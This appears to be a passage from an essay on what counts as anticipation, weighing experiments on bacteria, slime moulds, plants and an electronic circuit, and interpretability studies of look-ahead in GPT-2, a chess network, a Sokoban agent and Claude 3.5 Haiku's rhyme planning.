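That seems to be the right way to use the demanding view in general. The belief and desire tests identify acts that an animal performs for the sake of an outcome. We can call such acts planning, at least when the outcome is some way off. But much of what we ordinarily call anticipation isn't an act at all, or isn't for the sake of anything. A patient in a dentist's waiting room anticipates the drill and her heart beats faster, but she doesn't speed it up to bring something about. The pigeon in the omission experiment failed the belief test, though it apparently expected food the whole time.

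Habits create a further problem for the view. A new driver brakes at an amber light because she thinks about the red light that will follow. Twenty years later, her foot moves before she has thought about anything. If anticipation required her to act on a representation of the outcome, she would have stopped anticipating the red light as she became better at dealing with it. A defender could accept this and say that her habit only inherits its direction from her earlier thoughts. But then directedness can come from the past, as selectionists believe, and the defender needs a reason why a driver's past can supply it but a lineage's past can't. Dretske's reason was that when an individual learns, its internal states come to have different effects because of what they indicate.

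*Two kinds of purposive action* argues on similar grounds that no single model of explanation fits every purposive act. We may therefore do best to keep the demanding view for planning and require less of anticipation in general, such as an internal state that stands for the later event and can be wrong about it. The pigeon probably meets this weaker requirement. *E. coli* might too, if we accept a selectionist account of what its states are about, but nothing we know about the warmed cells suggests that they plan. A single cell gives no sign of changing its response to warmth because the response has stopped being useful, and it has no way to consider doing something else.

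## What experiments on bacteria, slime moulds and plants can show

Suppose two biologists watch *E. coli* turn down its genes for aerobic respiration when warmed. One thinks the cells are anticipating low oxygen. The other thinks they are reacting to warmth, and that the reaction is well timed because of natural selection. Both expect the same genes to change at the same moment, so repeating the observation won't settle the disagreement. Other experiments can help, because the five views depend on further facts, such as what happens inside the cell, what happened to its ancestors and whether it can change its response.

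In *Biological Prescience*, the entomologist Carrie Deans defines anticipatory processes as those "operating in the present to provide an anticipated future function". They depend on a signal that comes before the environment changes. A response to a signal that changes along with the environment always comes late, because a cell needs time to read its genes and make proteins. Deans expects anticipatory processes to evolve only where their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

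These criteria separate anticipation from late reaction quite well, and an experimenter can apply them without knowing much about how the organism works inside. But the second biologist can accept all of them, since a well-timed reaction to warmth is still a response to an earlier signal. The word "anticipated" in the definition also does not specify who does the anticipating.

Anticipation is sometimes hard to tell from reaction. *The cognitive cell* describes the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells gather into spore-bearing bodies when food is short. They start when nutrients drop, well before the food runs out, and stop if nutrients rise again. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* treats a low or falling level of a yeast's preferred nutrient as a cue that the nutrient will run out. A fall in food is both harmful now and a sign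 of a worse shortage to come, so a response to it may suit either the present shortage or the later one. Cases where the cue is quite unlike the event it predicts are more informative.

### Reversing what follows warmth

Before studying real bacteria, Tagkopoulos and colleagues ran a computer simulation in which they controlled the order of events. Cells with random networks of genes and proteins competed for food, which appeared shortly after either of two signals but not after both together. Making the protein that harvested the food took a lot of energy, so a cell did best if it made the protein only when food was about to arrive.

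Some populations evolved networks that did this. In the best of them, the first signal led to a protein that started production of the harvesting protein in an inactive form and kept it inactive. When the signal ended, the blocking protein soon broke down, and the harvesting protein became active as the food arrived. So a few chemical reactions are enough to bridge a delay between a cue and an event.

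Tagkopoulos and colleagues compared how gene activity across the whole genome of real bacteria changed after warming and after a fall in oxygen. The correlation between the two responses was 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. The correlation between the responses to low oxygen and ultraviolet light was −0.06, so warming and low oxygen are unlikely to just set off a general stress response.

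The researchers then bred the bacteria in a vessel where oxygen rose about 40 minutes after warming and fell about 40 minutes after cooling. The usual response to warming was now harmful, because the cells turned down aerobic respiration shortly before oxygen became plentiful. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than half. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the cells' response and the low-oxygen pattern was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one.

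This result helps the selectionist most, because the link weakened once it had become harmful.

The experiment gives the model view only limited support. In the ordinary strain, a fall in oxygen also switched on genes for coping with heat, although in the gut the warmth comes first. Perhaps warmth and low oxygen each put the cell into a state that goes with being in a gut. Such a state would be about the cell's present surroundings, much as a jay may treat a compartment as a place without breakfast. Tagkopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest that *E. coli* also uses events that occur together to reinforce its perception of where it is now. The experiment does little to support or weaken the other three views, because it didn't test whether any single cell could correct itself or represent an outcome, and an observer can describe the results without mentioning expectation.

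### Sugars and stresses that come in order

A link that works in only one direction would be better evidence that the order of events matters. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) reported such links in *E. coli* and yeast. Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes the experiments in detail.

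As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it meets the sugar lactose before another sugar, maltose. Mitchell used bacteria that glowed when particular genes became active. Lactose switched on the genes for using lactose and also raised the activity of the maltose genes, on average by a little over a third of the difference between their resting and maximum levels. Maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

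To find out whether early activation was useful, he grew some cells for three hours with lactose and others without it, then moved both groups to a medium with maltose as the only sugar. The cells that had been exposed to lactose grew slightly better. Exposure to the two sugars in the reverse order gave no advantage, and neither did earlier exposure to galactose or sucrose.

The yeast experiments followed the order of stresses in wine-making. Fermentation produces heat and then alcohol. When the sugar runs out, the yeast switches to respiration, which exposes it to chemical damage from reactive oxygen compounds (oxidative stress). Mild heat followed by mild alcohol made yeast 58 times as likely to survive severe oxidative stress. Salt stress, which isn't part of this sequence, made almost no difference. For each pair of stresses Mitchell tested, protection was stronger in the natural order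 than in the reverse.

Mitchell tested 29 yeast strains that each lacked one of the genes yeast switches on in response to heat. About 65% of them were more sensitive to oxidative stress than normal yeast, but none was significantly more sensitive to heat. This is unusually direct evidence that the response helps with the later oxidative stress and not with the heat that triggers it, contrary to what the second biologist might say.

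He also examined three populations of *E. coli* that had grown for 500 generations with lactose but no maltose. Lactose now activated their maltose genes much less, though maltose still activated them normally. In the evolved strain that he tested for growth, earlier contact with lactose no longer gave it an advantage on maltose.

Together, these results are strong evidence that selection maintained the links because of what usually came next. They also meet some of the model view's requirements, because the order of states inside the cell matches the order of events outside. But selection doesn't always produce such a link when one event regularly precedes another. Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose and then to heat 113 times over nearly four months, and found no sign that maltose had begun to prepare the cells for heat. The cells became more resistant to heat whether or not maltose came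 first.

### Some reasons for caution

One-way protection between two stresses doesn't always mean that they occurred in a one-way order. *Yeast Adapts to a Changing Stressful Environment by Evolving* describes populations that alternated between salt stress and oxidative stress every ten generations. Each stress followed the other equally regularly, yet the yeast evolved so that oxidative stress protected it against salt, but not the reverse. Some asymmetry may come from the chemistry of the stresses.

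Claims about the natural order also depend on what researchers know about the habitat. Mitchell used galactose as a control because he thought it had no special connection with maltose. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, a later study of seven carbon sources in the gut, predicted that galactose would prepare the cell for maltose, but it turned the maltose genes down. If galactose had turned the genes up, the result would have supported the later prediction but counted against Mitchell's claim that the response is specific to lactose. Overall, 67% of the responses in the later study fitted the expected pattern.

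Cells also make many proteins they don't need at the time, and preparation is only one possible reason. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* looked for anticipation in *Shewanella oneidensis* by comparing 203 pairs of growth conditions, and found a statistically significant result in only two. In the stronger result, cells growing on amino acids switched on genes that would help them grow on gelatin, which is made of chains of amino acids. The researchers suspected that the bacterium couldn't tell the two foods apart. The low number isn't very surprising, because laboratory conditions needn't follow one another in nature, but it is a good reason not to treat every unneeded protein as a preparation.

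### Whether the cell or its lineage learns

Biologists often describe these results in terms of animal learning. Tagkopoulos and colleagues use the phrase "associative learning", and Mitchell compares his bacteria to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. In the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009), Mitchell's supervisor Yitzhak Pilpel says that in microorganisms "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar."

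The end result is similar only if we look at the whole population. When Pavlov stopped giving food after the sound, the same dogs that had salivated at it gradually stopped salivating. The lactose-fed bacteria changed over 500 generations, presumably because mutants that wasted fewer resources on maltose genes left more descendants. As far as we know, no individual cell detected that the maltose had failed to arrive.

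An average can hide this difference. If a population's response to a cue falls by half, every cell may be responding half as strongly, or half of the cells may be responding fully and the rest not at all. Measurements pooled across millions of cells are the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers can follow single cells, or give genetically identical cells different experiences and test them before mutations can spread.

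The idea of an individual is hard to apply to bacteria. In Mitchell's experiment, many cells probably divided after meeting lactose and before using maltose, so the cell that used resources to make the maltose proteins may not have been the one that benefited. Daughter cells inherit their mother's proteins, so it seems natural to say that the mother prepared on their behalf. In the experiment that switched yeast between stresses every ten generations, though, most cells lived and divided without ever meeting the second stress.

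*Trusting the hand that feeds* extends this to simulated microbes that received fresh food on a regular schedule. Populations evolved to fit the schedule without any advance cue, and in some of them the timing was a property of the whole system rather than of any individual. A selectionist can accept a lineage or a population as the beneficiary of a response. Someone who thinks that only a self-maintaining system anticipates in its own right needs to identify that system, and in these experiments it is rarely the single cell.

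### Clocks that run without a cue

Circadian clocks, internal rhythms with a period of about a day, are probably the least disputed examples of early timing in organisms without brains. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes cyanobacteria that use one to separate two incompatible processes. They photosynthesise by day, producing oxygen, which interferes with the enzyme they use to take nitrogen from the air. They therefore begin to make more of this enzyme just before dark.

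To rule out a reaction to fading light, which could produce much the same timing, biologists keep the organisms in constant conditions. The rhythm continues, so the cells still prepare for night even when none comes. Light resets the clock, but between resets the clock needs no outside signal.

Experiments with altered clocks show that a clock's timing affects how well a cell competes. In 1998, Carl Johnson and colleagues grew mixtures of cyanobacteria whose clocks had different periods. A strain with a period of about 23 hours took over in artificial days of 22 hours, while a strain with a period of about 30 hours took over in 30-hour days. In a later study, a strain without a working clock lost to normal cells when light and dark alternated, but did at least as well as normal cells in constant light. The benefit of a clock therefore seems to come from keeping time with outside events, as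 the selection view requires.

Such a clock can serve as a predictive model in Rosen's sense, as the KaiC cycle does in cyanobacteria, but an individual cell can learn only what time to set it to. If the light comes six hours late for several days, the cell's clock shifts to match. But the cell inherits the clock's period and can't turn a 25-hour clock into a 30-hour one.

### A slime mould that slows for a missing event

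In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues reported that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* could pick up a new rhythm in its own lifetime. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes the mould as a single cell with millions of nuclei, which can spread over 900 square centimetres and creep at up to 5 centimetres an hour. Its contents flow rhythmically back and forth through a network of tubes.

Saigusa's team let slime moulds creep in warm, moist air and gave them three bursts of cooler, drier air at equal intervals, for example once an hour. The moulds slowed down during each burst. The air then stayed warm and moist, but many of the moulds slowed again at about the time a fourth burst would have been due.

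The moulds didn't slow on time very reliably. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* that between 35% and 60% did so, depending on the interval. Only about 10% slowed at all three of the next times a burst would have been due, and about 40% slowed at none of them. When given a single new burst hours later, some moulds that had returned to a steady speed slowed again one interval after it.

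Saigusa and colleagues explained the behaviour with a model of many chemical oscillators that run at different speeds. A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose that each burst gives every oscillator the same push, and that the bursts come 60 minutes apart:

- An oscillator with a 60-minute period is at the same point in its cycle each time, so the three pushes add up, as they do when someone pushes a child on a swing.
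- An oscillator with a 40-minute period goes through one and a half cycles between bursts. The second push cancels the first, which leaves the effect of only one.
- An oscillator with a 90-minute period goes through two-thirds of a cycle between bursts, and the three pushes cancel out completely.

After the third burst, the 60-minute oscillators are therefore swinging most strongly. An hour later they all reach the same point again, and if the mould slows whenever this happens, it slows when the next burst would be due. Oscillators with periods close to 60 minutes drift out of step. One with a 57-minute period is 3 minutes early after an hour and 9 minutes early after three. This could explain why later slowdowns are rarer, and a new burst could bring the drifting oscillators back into step.

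This explanation includes no expectation of dry air, and an electronic circuit can copy the behaviour, as the next section describes. The case will therefore appeal to someone who thinks that anticipation lies in the observer's description. But explaining how something works doesn't show that it isn't a model. The strongest oscillators match the interval between the bursts, run ahead of the next burst, and cause the mould to change its speed, which comes close to meeting Rosen's definition.

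The selection view has less evidence to draw on here. Researchers haven't shown that slowing early protects a mould, or that its ancestors met dry air at regular intervals. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* describes rhythmic movement as the slime mould's "core business", so its ability to pick up a rhythm could be a by-product of the way it moves and feeds. The mould is the opposite of *E. coli* in that the individual adjusts to its own recent past, but we have little evidence that the adjustment benefits it.

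### An amoeba in the dark

Mueller and colleagues tried a similar experiment with *Amoeba proteus*, a much smaller and faster cell. They filmed the flow inside 21 amoebae in darkness and gave each cell four pulses of blue light, which slows the flow. The dark period between pulses was fixed for each cell but ranged from 60 to 100 seconds across cells, and the light stayed off after the fourth pulse.

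When the fifth pulse would have come, the median speed fell by about 30%, then recovered. Nineteen of the 21 cells slowed by more than 20%. Mueller and colleagues saw the effect about equally often at each interval, which suggests that it wasn't an after-effect with a fixed delay, although each interval had only four to eight cells.

They also report that six cells slowed at all three missing pulses, and conclude that about a third of the amoebae kept the rhythm for several minutes. The result for the first missing pulse is striking, but the evidence for a lasting rhythm is weak. By the same 20% standard, five cells "slowed" in the first stretch of filming before any light, and eight in the second. Eight also slowed at the second missing pulse, when the median speed didn't differ significantly from the speeds just before and after. The experimenters also knew which part of the film they were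 measuring.

### Leaves that turn before sunrise

Some plants, including the Mediterranean mallow *Lavatera cretica*, turn their leaves to follow the Sun during the day and turn them back overnight to face the place where it will rise. In the 1980s, Amnon Schwartz and Dov Koller reported that the mallow's leaves kept this up for a few days without the Sun to follow.

Young sunflowers do something similar. Their stems bend back and forth because one side grows faster by day and the other by night. In 2016, Hagop Atamian, Stacey Harmer and colleagues moved sunflowers from a field to a room with constant light overhead, where the plants kept bending back and forth for several days. The plants also followed a lamp across the room and turned back in time for its return when the artificial day lasted about 24 hours, but not when it lasted 30. In the field, plants grew about a tenth less when the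 researchers prevented them from tracking the Sun.

So the turning isn't a reaction to the morning light, and it benefits the plant. It depends on a day of about 24 hours, which suggests an inherited clock that can't learn just any rhythm. But a seed may land any way round, and its genes can't specify which side of the stem will face east. The plant has to get that from the light it has received. This needn't involve anything like a memory of sunrise, because a very simple rule might be enough, such as bending back at night from wherever the light was last. Even so, the response combines an inherited rhythm with a direction from the plant's own past.

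### Peas, fans and a failed replication

In 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues made a much bolder claim, that pea seedlings can learn by association. They grew each seedling at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube, where it would eventually have to grow into one arm or the other. For three days they repeatedly turned on a fan and, an hour later, a light. The fan and the light were in the same arm for some seedlings and in opposite arms for others.

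In the test, Gagliano and colleagues ran the fan without the light. They placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the connection between fan and light should grow into one arm of the maze, and a seedling that just grew towards where the light had last been should grow into the other. Between 60% and 70% of the trained seedlings grew into the arm where the fan indicated that light would be. All the seedlings tested without a fan grew towards where the light had last been.

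If this is right, peas provide the kind of case that *E. coli* does not. A breeze does not resemble light, peas have no obvious history in which one signalled the other, and seedlings with different training responded to the same fan in opposite ways. Past benefits to the lineage couldn't explain that difference, so the individual plant must have acquired the link between fan and light.

Gagliano and colleagues' result may not be right. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and whoever judged the seedlings' direction of growth didn't know how they had been trained. He found no evidence that the fan affected where trained seedlings grew. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his conditions differed from theirs in ways that could matter. One failed replication doesn't prove that peas can't learn, but Markel's study was larger and better controlled, so it would be unwise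 to base an account of anticipation on the original result.

### Whether plants anticipate literally

In a 2019 reply to Fred Adams, Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo argued that we can describe plants as cognitive agents "in a non-metaphorical way". Adams had treated plant behaviour as a rigid response to present conditions. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answered that plants make decisions, learn, remember and anticipate in ways often analogous to what animals do.

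Jon Mallatt and colleagues took the opposite side in 2021, as part of a broader case against claims that plants are conscious. They argued that nobody has shown plants to perform the proactive, anticipatory behaviour that goes with consciousness. In their view, plants have only been shown to sense stimuli and follow them reactively. They added that learning of the kind Gagliano reported wouldn't show consciousness even if it were real.

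The sunflower is a problem for the general claim that plants don't anticipate, because it turns east in the dark, when it has no stimulus to follow. In the neutral sense, it clearly anticipates. Mallatt and colleagues can reply that a clock isn't the sort of anticipation they meant, and that seems fair as far as consciousness is concerned. But their reply leaves open whether the plant's response is about the sunrise, which is a separate question from whether the plant feels anything.

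Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's case requires anticipation in more than the neutral sense, and the evidence supports this less well. Two behaviours may be alike only in their timing. Learned association would have been a much closer parallel with animals, so the pea experiment matters more to their case than to Mallatt's.

Forsman and Jussila (2026), in *Plant emotion revisited*, deny that plants feel or experience anything, but treat learning, memory and anticipation as decentralised properties of a plant's signalling system, which they compare to emotion. They suggest that researchers could recognise this system by measuring electrical signals. Such measurements may show how a plant coordinates its responses, but a signal before dawn could come from a plant that anticipates sunrise or from one that merely keeps time.

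### Four tests, and an experiment worth doing

The experiments suggest four tests, each of which excludes a different rival explanation:

- Remove the event. If the response still comes when the event is due, the event itself can't be setting it off.
- Reverse the order. If the cue prepares the organism for the event but the event doesn't prepare it for the cue, a general stress response becomes less likely.
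- Change the interval. If the response moves to the new time, it isn't just an after-effect with a fixed delay.
- Find out who adjusts. If a single organism changes its response after the event has repeatedly failed to follow, the change can't be due to selection among its descendants.

Passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee passing the fourth. The lactose response of *E. coli* passes when researchers remove maltose or reverse the order of the sugars, but only the lineage adjusts, not the individual cell. An individual slime mould does respond to a change of interval. Its slowdowns also fade after the bursts stop, but this may not be a correction, since its oscillators may just have drifted apart. The slowdown returns after a single burst, which fits that explanation but isn't conclusive, because a response that an animal has unlearned can also come back after one reminder.

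In a better experiment, researchers would give a slime mould a harmless cue unlike dry air, such as a brief vibration, at irregular times, and follow each cue with dry air after a fixed delay. Oscillators tuned to a regular beat could not help the mould predict cues that came irregularly. If the mould came to slow after the vibration alone, and stopped doing so once dry air no longer followed, that individual would have acquired the link and then lost it because of what followed the vibration. The selectionist could still say that evolution had equipped the mould to learn, and the second biologist could still call each slowdown a reaction to vibration, but the result would rule out the explanation that selection among the mould's ancestors had timed that reaction.

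## What tests on circuits and neural networks can show

The slime mould that slows when a burst of dry air is missing is hard to interpret partly because nobody knows exactly what happens inside it. In *Memristive model of amoeba's learning*, Pershin, La Fontaine and Di Ventra (2008) designed an electronic circuit that behaves in much the same way, and we can write down the value of every component in a circuit. If looking inside a system can settle whether it anticipates, looking inside this circuit should settle it.

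### A circuit that slows for a missing pulse

In Pershin's computer-simulated circuit, the external voltage stands for the weather. A small positive voltage means warm, moist air, and a brief negative pulse means cold, dry air. The voltage across a capacitor stands for the mould's speed.

The capacitor and an inductor form an oscillator, in which current flows back and forth. The circuit's memory is a *memristor*, a resistor whose resistance depends on the voltages it has had across it before. It sits alongside the capacitor, where a low resistance drains the oscillation quickly and a high one drains it slowly. Training works as follows:

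1. During steady good weather the memristor's resistance is low, so any oscillation soon dies out.
2. Pulses of bad weather arrive in time with the oscillator. Each one pushes it at the same point in its cycle, and the swings grow.
3. The swings pass a threshold voltage, and the memristor's resistance climbs rapidly.
4. The pulses stop, but the oscillation now lasts longer, so the "speed" dips again when the next pulse would have been due.

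Irregular pulses change the resistance much less. A single pulse some time later causes several dips in a trained circuit but no significant ones in an untrained circuit, as it did in the moulds.

The circuit equations show how much difference the memristor makes. An oscillation shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ*t*), where

γ = ½ [1/(*MC*) + *R*/*L*]

and *M* is the memristor's resistance, *C* the capacitance, *L* the inductance and *R* an ordinary resistance. Traversa, Pershin and Di Ventra (2013), in *Memory Models of Adaptive Behaviour*, simulated a slightly improved version with *C* = 1, *L* = 2 and *R* = 0.1, in which training raised *M* from about 3 ohms to 20. With these values γ falls from 0.19 to 0.05 per second. A cycle lasts about 9 seconds, so the oscillation keeps about 18% of its size from one cycle to the next before training and about 64% afterwards.

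The memristor's resistance records only that pulses came at roughly the right rhythm, not when the next one is due. The capacitor and inductor fix that rhythm at 2π√(*LC*), or 8.9 seconds, before any training begins. Pershin's circuit therefore learned only intervals between about 8 and 10 seconds, whereas slime moulds learn a wide range.

To widen the range, Traversa and colleagues considered using either many oscillators with different periods or a single oscillator whose period adapts to the pulses. They suggest training moulds on two rhythms at once to distinguish these possibilities, because many oscillators could learn both rhythms but a single adaptive one could learn only one. They also predict that weak changes in the weather would leave no memory. In their simulation, pulses of 1.8 volts trained the circuit but pulses of 1.6 volts did not.

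The circuit shows that this behaviour can occur without any expectation of dry air, but it does not show that the mould works the same way. Pershin and colleagues suggest that the mould's memory may lie in channels that form when pressure turns its inner gel to liquid, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms may be involved.

People who know everything about the circuit and agree about every voltage can still disagree about whether it anticipates. One can call it an oscillator that loses energy more slowly after being pushed, while another can say that its raised resistance is a record of regular pulses, which it uses to prepare for the next one. The voltages stand for weather only because Pershin and colleagues chose to read them that way, and the dip in "speed" does nothing for the circuit. Examining the circuit corrected a mistake about what the memristor stores, but didn't settle whether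 the stored state is about anything.

### Preparing for later words, or leaving them breadcrumbs

Researchers can also read every number in a neural network, but there may be billions of them and nobody assigned them meanings. A lot of work therefore goes into finding out what the internal states do.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Most language models are transformers, which compute internal states at each position in the text and can use them at later positions. By 2023, researchers had found that they could partly predict tokens further ahead from the states at one position. This could be planning, but Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*

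In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even if it is useless for the present one. With *breadcrumbs*, the network computes what the present token needs, and this happens to help later as well. Pre-caching is like chopping onions in the morning for the evening's stew. Breadcrumbs are like the bones of a chicken roasted for lunch, which turn out to make good stock in the evening.

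Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how they trained the network. Training adjusts a network's settings to reduce its prediction errors. Write ℓ*ⱼ* for the error at position *j* and θ*ᵢ* for the settings used at position *i*. Ordinary training follows the sum of the terms

∂ℓ*ⱼ*/∂θ*ᵢ* for every *i* ≤ *j*

so it adjusts what happens at a position partly for the sake of later positions. (All positions actually share the same settings, and the adjustments add up.) *Myopic* training keeps only the terms with *i* = *j*. Later positions can still read earlier states, but nothing in training rewards an earlier position for being helpful. If the myopic network predicts worse, the difference, or *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching was worth.

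The first test used an artificial task in which the answer was sometimes a sum of ten complicated functions, one for each of the last ten inputs. A small network can't easily compute all ten at the last moment, but it can compute each one when its input arrives. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. A network that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26.

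The ordinary network prepared even when each position had only a 1% chance of needing the sum. Any one value then had about a 90% chance of never being used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so the network, like the bacteria in the well-aired vessel, was usually preparing for something that didn't happen.

Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters, and measured its error by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

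| Version of GPT-2 | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the error by 2.05 after ordinary training and by 1.93 after myopic training. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit without preparing for later tokens, so most of what looked like preparation was breadcrumbs, meaning information computed for the current token that also helped predict later ones.

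In the Pythia family of models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, which suggests that larger networks do more pre-caching. But Wu and colleagues gave the Pythia models myopic training only after ordinary training, so these results aren't strictly comparable with those for GPT-2. All these networks are small by current standards, and the GPT-2 figures shouldn't be taken to describe models in use now.

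The comparison tests the origin of a response directly. Researchers cannot rerun the history of *E. coli* in a world where warmth was never followed by low oxygen, but with enough computing power they can retrain a network with the later benefits removed. If a state disappears, the original network had it because of those benefits, which is roughly what the selection view requires.

But a state can be preparation for a later event without being about it, just as chopped onions are preparation for a stew without being about the stew. Likewise, the value stored in the artificial task was a fact about an input that had already arrived. To find something more like an expectation, researchers have looked for states that correspond to the later event itself.

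### The next move but one in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the program's search through possible continuations, leaving a 109-million-parameter network that picks a move in a single pass. Each of its 15 layers has a separate state for each of the 64 squares. They looked for information about the *third move*, which Leela would play after its own first move and the opponent's reply.

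One of their three lines of evidence came from a *probe*, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal states. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings reached only 15%, so the probe's own training can't alone explain the higher figure. Still, a probe can show only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

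To test for use, they replaced individual states:

1. Take a puzzle with one winning move, and make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that alters which move Leela prefers.
2. Run the network on both positions and record its states.
3. Run it on the original again, but swap in the state of one square from the altered position.
4. Measure how far its preference for the winning move falls.

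In the tenth layer, swapping the state of the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the winning move, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no such special role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

They also found a route by which information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they set a single number along this route to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles.

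This would be hard to explain if Leela relied only on what the current position looks like. But Jenner and colleagues selected the puzzles, starting with 900,000 and keeping the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the square Leela had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. So Leela looks ahead in some positions, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

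They also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that general preferences Leela acquired in training can override it. Human players do something similar when they see the right move but play the usual one. If anticipation requires acting because of a represented outcome, finding the representation isn't enough to show anticipation, even if that representation affects the choice of move in other positions.

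### Steering a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays it well. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate part for predicting the results of its actions.

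Bush and colleagues count a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does.

The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions usually made paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows became more accurate.

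For the intervention, they built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network takes the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the states of squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for random patterns of similar size in brackets:

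| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's path | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random patterns' results varied widely, but the overall difference is large. Changing a box's path was clearly less reliable, and in the first layer it failed almost half the time.

These figures have two limitations. The researchers reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, so we don't know whether the network would have kept to the new plan by itself. And although the interventions show that plans guide the network's behavior, the evidence that it evaluates those plans comes mostly from looking at examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether agents in general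 can learn to plan.

The arrows also work rather like signposts, which show drivers which way to turn at a junction but not when they will reach it. The network can follow its arrows from square to square and update them as it goes, so in Hoerl and McCormack's terms it may have a very good shopping list but no diary, meaning that it represents what to do but not when.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

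In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line is a definite later event. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produces that word. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit".

To trace how it did this, they built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million *features*, internal units that often stand for something a person can recognise. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. In the original network, they then suppressed these features at the line break and strengthened one for "green". Haiku wrote a different line, about a garden, that ended in "green". Making the same change at other positions did not affect the final word.

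The change at the line break altered the last word of the line, and the earlier words changed to suit the new ending. This shouldn't happen if the network chose each word as it came and selected a rhyme only at the last moment.

However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or Haiku doesn't always plan. They say their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

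Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. But steering experiments from 2026 suggest that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep the relevant state at the last word of the first line, not at the line break. This difference may matter, since a state at "it" that favours words rhyming with "grab it" could be part of how the network represents the sound of what it has just read, and so a breadcrumb. A "rabbit" state at a line break is harder to explain this way because a line break has no sound.

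*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, in which a planning state must help cause both the later word and the earlier words that make it fit. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, whereas "lawyer" would need "a". Some models have features for "accountant" that make them write "an", and removing those features changes what they write.

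In couplets, the models it examined often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. A model can therefore have a rhyme ready and still do little to lead up to it. Steering the models towards a chosen word brought out some planning, especially in larger models. How far ahead a network prepares also seems to depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks prepared mainly for the next few tokens when they generated text from a formal grammar, but further ahead when they had to find a path. The rabbit example therefore shows that Haiku can plan ahead, but it does not show that language models usually do.

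### Events that the network brings about itself

Leela plays the third move, the Sokoban player pushes the box, and Haiku writes "rabbit". In each case the later event is the network's own action, and the state that corresponds to that action helps cause it. This makes the state as much like an intention, or a stored instruction, as a prediction. *E. coli* is different, because turning down its genes for aerobic respiration doesn't make the oxygen in the gut fall.

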